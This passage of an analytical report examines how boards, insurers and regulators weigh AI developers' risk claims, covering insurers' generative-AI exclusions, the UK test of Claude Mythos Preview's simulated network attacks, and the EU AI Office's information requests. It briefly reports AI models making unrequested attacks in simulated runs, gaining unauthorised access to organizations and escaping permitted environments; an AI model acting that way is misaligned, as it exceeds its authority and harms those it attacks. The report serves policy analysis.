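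The result supports OpenAI's caution about the unguarded model. It is much weaker evidence about the released model, because the classifiers might have stopped the attack. The attack also showed what the model tends to do as well as what it can do, and a capability rating leaves out the danger from those tendencies. A bank's board that read only "Critical, with safeguards" would probably have expected the danger to come from human hackers.

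Evaluators can run a cyberattack on simulated networks many times without hurting anyone. A comparable test in biology needs people, a laboratory and months of work, which is one reason the 2025 ratings stayed precautionary for so long.

### Insurers and the option to exclude

Insurers can cap what they pay for AI losses or refuse to cover them, but they cannot add safeguards to a developer's model. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined AI incidents, US lawsuits, state laws and the policy documents that insurers file with state regulators. According to *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026), the RAND report sorts insurers into three groups. Some exclude AI losses, some explicitly cover them, and the largest group has policies that do neither.

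The exclusions mostly began with the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. ISO writes standard forms that appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, which the National Law Review lists as CG 40 47, CG 40 48 and CG 35 08. The first removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. Under such wording, an insurer may not have to show that AI was the main cause of a loss.

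WR Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for some specialty policies. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* describes a version that would bar claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even where AI was a minor part of a product. According to Hinton, the exclusion Berkley filed also applies to what a company says about AI, so an executive sued for exaggerating what the company's software can do would not be insured.

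Insurers have filed many AI exclusions, but it is unclear how many policies contain them. AIG told regulators that it had "no plans to implement" its proposed exclusions immediately but wanted the option. RAND had no data on how many insurers had added the ISO exclusion forms to their policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026, but describes their rollout as limited. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* relays a report that state regulators approved more than 80% of exclusion requests by Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers.

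Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a lawyer, Alana McMullin, who saw more and more insurers filing to use the exclusion forms. She told Carrier Management (2026) that these insurers would probably go on to adopt the forms, though it might not be clear how widely until policies came up for renewal. An insurer can hold an approved exclusion at little cost and wait for evidence before using it, but its policyholders cannot be sure of having the same cover next year.

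Most insured AI risk currently sits in policies that were not written with AI in mind. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports an estimate by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is in this "silent" cover and "largely unpriced". The startup sells AI policies, so it has an interest in the finding, but the insurance broker Aon gives a similar figure. Insurers in the premium experiments charged more when they saw that a probability was ambiguous, yet many insurers seem to be covering AI risk without charging for it at all. RAND expects silent cover to lead to more disputes over claims.

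### Ambiguity and simultaneous losses

Insurers give two main reasons for avoiding AI, and better disclosure would help with only one of them. The first is that they can't judge the risk. Mosaic Insurance called the output of large language models "a black box" and declined to cover risks from models like ChatGPT, although it sells cover for other AI-enhanced software. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes this as the most basic obstacle. Insurers cannot see which models their clients run, how they manage them, or whether clients have the controls they claim.

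The second reason is that many losses could arrive at once. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a failure at a shared supplier that caused a thousand losses together. Leung (2026) warns in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* that the failure of one widely used model could hit many insurers at the same time.

An invented example separates ambiguity from correlation. Suppose 1,000 companies each have exactly a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million through AI. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and will pay more than $20 million in only about 0.15% of years. If all the companies use one model and the losses occur only when that model fails, the insurer still expects to pay $10 million a year, but it has a 1% chance each year of paying $1 billion. The insurer already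 knows every probability, so a perfect model report would not make the second case easier to insure.

*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) also lists very large losses and insurers' lack of information as separate obstacles. The terms insurers have chosen give some idea of which obstacle worries them.

| What insurers do | Reason it fits best |
|---|---|
| Mosaic declines risks from large language models | Ambiguity |
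| Some AI policies exclude "black-box" systems that the client cannot explain | Ambiguity |
| Chubb covers certain AI incidents but excludes widespread events | Simultaneous losses |
| Munich Re limits its policy on AI errors to $50 million | Either |
| WR Berkley excludes any use of AI from some policies | Either |

Chubb's term is the clearest because it covers the isolated incidents, which an insurer that objected only to unknown probabilities would have no reason to do. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* summarises a study by Martin Eling that makes a similar distinction. He thinks insurers can manage errors with clear causes and limited losses, but that failures affecting many organizations at once are much harder to cover.

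Past claims do not help much with either problem. In the databases RAND examined, 60% of 249 lawsuits over generative AI were about intellectual property or improper training, and 84% of 713 public incidents involved misinformation or deepfakes. An underwriter could learn a good deal about copyright suits from these records, but almost nothing about the risk that a model helps someone attack a power grid.

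### Small policies priced on simulated tests

Insurers that do cover AI often base the policy on simulated tests of how often a model makes mistakes. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Hindustan Times, calls these tests a de facto audit. It adds that insurers sell such policies to the large AI companies partly as a way to reassure regulators and investors.

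The tests can reduce some of the ambiguity about ordinary errors. If a model makes no serious mistake in 3,000 independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 0.1%. A customer running a million such tasks a year could still have up to about 1,000 serious mistakes. The calculation assumes that the simulated tasks resemble the customer's, and the insurer can learn little from it about an agent that breaks out of its permitted environment.

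The size of a policy also limits what a regulator can infer from it. A $50 million policy would cover at most 0.5% of a $10 billion loss, and insurers who specialise in AI told the newspaper that the biggest developers could face liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions. The regulator can infer that an underwriter found the first $50 million worth covering at the price. The policy is no evidence about the chance of a much larger loss, because the insurer would not have to pay anything above the limit.

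Anthropic told investors much the same in its registration statement. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, the company warned that any single insurer, and perhaps even the whole industry, might lack "sufficient capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident. More disclosure could improve insurers' expertise, but additional capacity would have to come from investors or governments.

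Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere. Marsh earns its money by arranging cover, but its point that exclusions would increase disputes is consistent with RAND's findings on unclear wording. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes that insurers require clients to test and monitor their AI, as they already require security controls before selling cyber cover. The article considers this better than exclusions and cites insurers that guaranteed opaque mortgage products before 2008 without demanding more transparency.

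That comparison could equally justify an insurer's refusal to cover what it cannot inspect. Requiring clients to manage risk helps only if someone verifies that they do, which again raises the problem CSIS described.

Insurance cover for AI risk is growing mainly where losses are limited. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that from 1 January 2027 the insurer Cowbell will offer small and medium-sized US businesses a separate policy for AI agents that exceed their authority, expose data or produce unsafe output. Developers of the models behind these agents may find no cover at the scale they need.

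### Officials and Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software, and governments had to respond. The company withheld the model from general release and gave it to selected organizations so that they could repair their systems first. Outsiders could check only a small part of the claim, because publishing details of unrepaired flaws would have helped attackers.

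Before any government had published a test, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, called in the heads of large banks to discuss the threat. They were relying mostly on the company's claims, but a warning does little harm if the danger turns out to be exaggerated.

About a week after the announcement, the UK AI Security Institute published its own results. Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. The 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 11% to 60%. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company. British ministers then wrote to business leaders about the threat, citing the institute's findings.

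Officials in both countries issued warnings, but the British officials could cite evidence from outside Anthropic. The test confirmed that the model could carry out a long attack, but not that it could do so against a bank with a good security team. A bank's board would need to know that before deciding how much to spend on new defences.

### The European Commission's questions

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which he thought understated their significance. Developers of the most capable models got extra questions about their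 duties to test for and reduce severe risks.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* first reported that the EU had asked AI developers to detail their safety practices, but it did not name any company. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* distinguishes two sets of requests. In one, the Commission asked leading developers about safety, security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models in use. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Some news reports merged the two, giving the impression that the Commission was questioning over 30 companies about safety.

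In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the requests concerned OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organizations. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents.

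The Commission can enforce its requests in ways that a bank or an insurer cannot. It can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and if the answers do not settle the matter, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. Fines for breaches such as poor safeguards can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) adds that the Commission can restrict or recall a model in extreme cases. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on what developers report.

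The Commission was still reviewing the answers in October, and Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) stresses that the requests do not establish a breach. Asking first was reasonable because the value of the companies' evidence depended heavily on undisclosed details, but it left the models on the market in the meantime. The answers are confidential unless the Commission or the companies publish them, so insurers have learned little so far.

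### Overstating and understating danger

Critics accuse developers both of exaggerating danger for publicity and of playing it down so that they can release their products. Virkkunen raises both concerns in cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She suggests that industry warnings about human extinction could be marketing, and that competition could push companies to release insufficiently tested products. She also argues that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

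Her last point is a strong objection to a developer that expects its safeguards to fail, but a weaker one to a precautionary rating, which describes what the model might do without safeguards. A company can consistently believe that its model is dangerous without safeguards and acceptable with them, but it should then give readers evidence about the safeguards.

The charge of exaggeration has some support in biology. Kaplan spoke of something like COVID, but the trial found no clear benefit to novices from models of that period. In cybersecurity, independent tests have mostly supported the developers' warnings. The British institute found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated attack. If Anthropic had inflated its claims, the institute could have found an ordinary model. Withholding a product that customers would pay for is also an expensive way to get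 publicity, although a company may hope to earn the money back later.

The evidence that companies understate risk concerns different claims. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal how severely Mythos 5 would misbehave, Anthropic's weapons screening had a gap for eleven months, and Google DeepMind left out human scores that would have made Gemini 2.5 Pro look more capable. Mistakes may explain all three as well as dishonesty does. But each left readers more reassured than they should have been, and the companies had little commercial reason to look for such problems.

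The two charges can both be true, because developers benefit when people believe that their models are powerful and that their controls are strong. Saying that a model may be dangerously capable also advertises it, and saying that safeguards make it acceptable allows the company to sell it. A board or insurer should be more sceptical of the claim about safeguards, because outsiders have tested it less often and the incidents of 2026 contradicted it more than once. They should also give less weight to Anthropic's warning to investors, because a company that has disclosed a risk in a share offering is harder to sue over it later and loses little by describing the risk in broad terms.

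| Case | Claim | What outsiders could check | Decision | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out that it needed ASL-3 | The policy and summarised tests | Release with ASL-3 safeguards | No clear benefit to novices in a small trial of mid-2025 models; a gap in screening until April 2026 |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | "High" in biology, without definitive evidence | Test scores, which were similar to o3's | Release with added safeguards | The same trial, which could not exclude a doubling of success |
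| GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026 | First "cannot rule out" Critical, then Critical in cybersecurity | Little before release | Internal work paused, then a restricted release | Unrequested attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs without cyber classifiers |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Able to find and exploit serious software flaws | A few published flaws, then a British government test | Anthropic restricted access, and officials warned banks and businesses | Three of ten simulated attacks completed, with no active defenders |
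| Insurers, 2025 to 2026 | AI risk is hard to judge, and losses may coincide | Filings, but not how many policies contain the exclusions | Optional exclusions, small policies and much silent cover | 2,369 exclusions filed by mid-2026 but limited use; new cover for small firms from January 2027 |
| European Commission, August 2026 onwards | Developers' voluntary documents were insufficient | The subjects of the requests, but not the answers | Formal requests for information and plans for its own tests | Answers under review in October 2026 |
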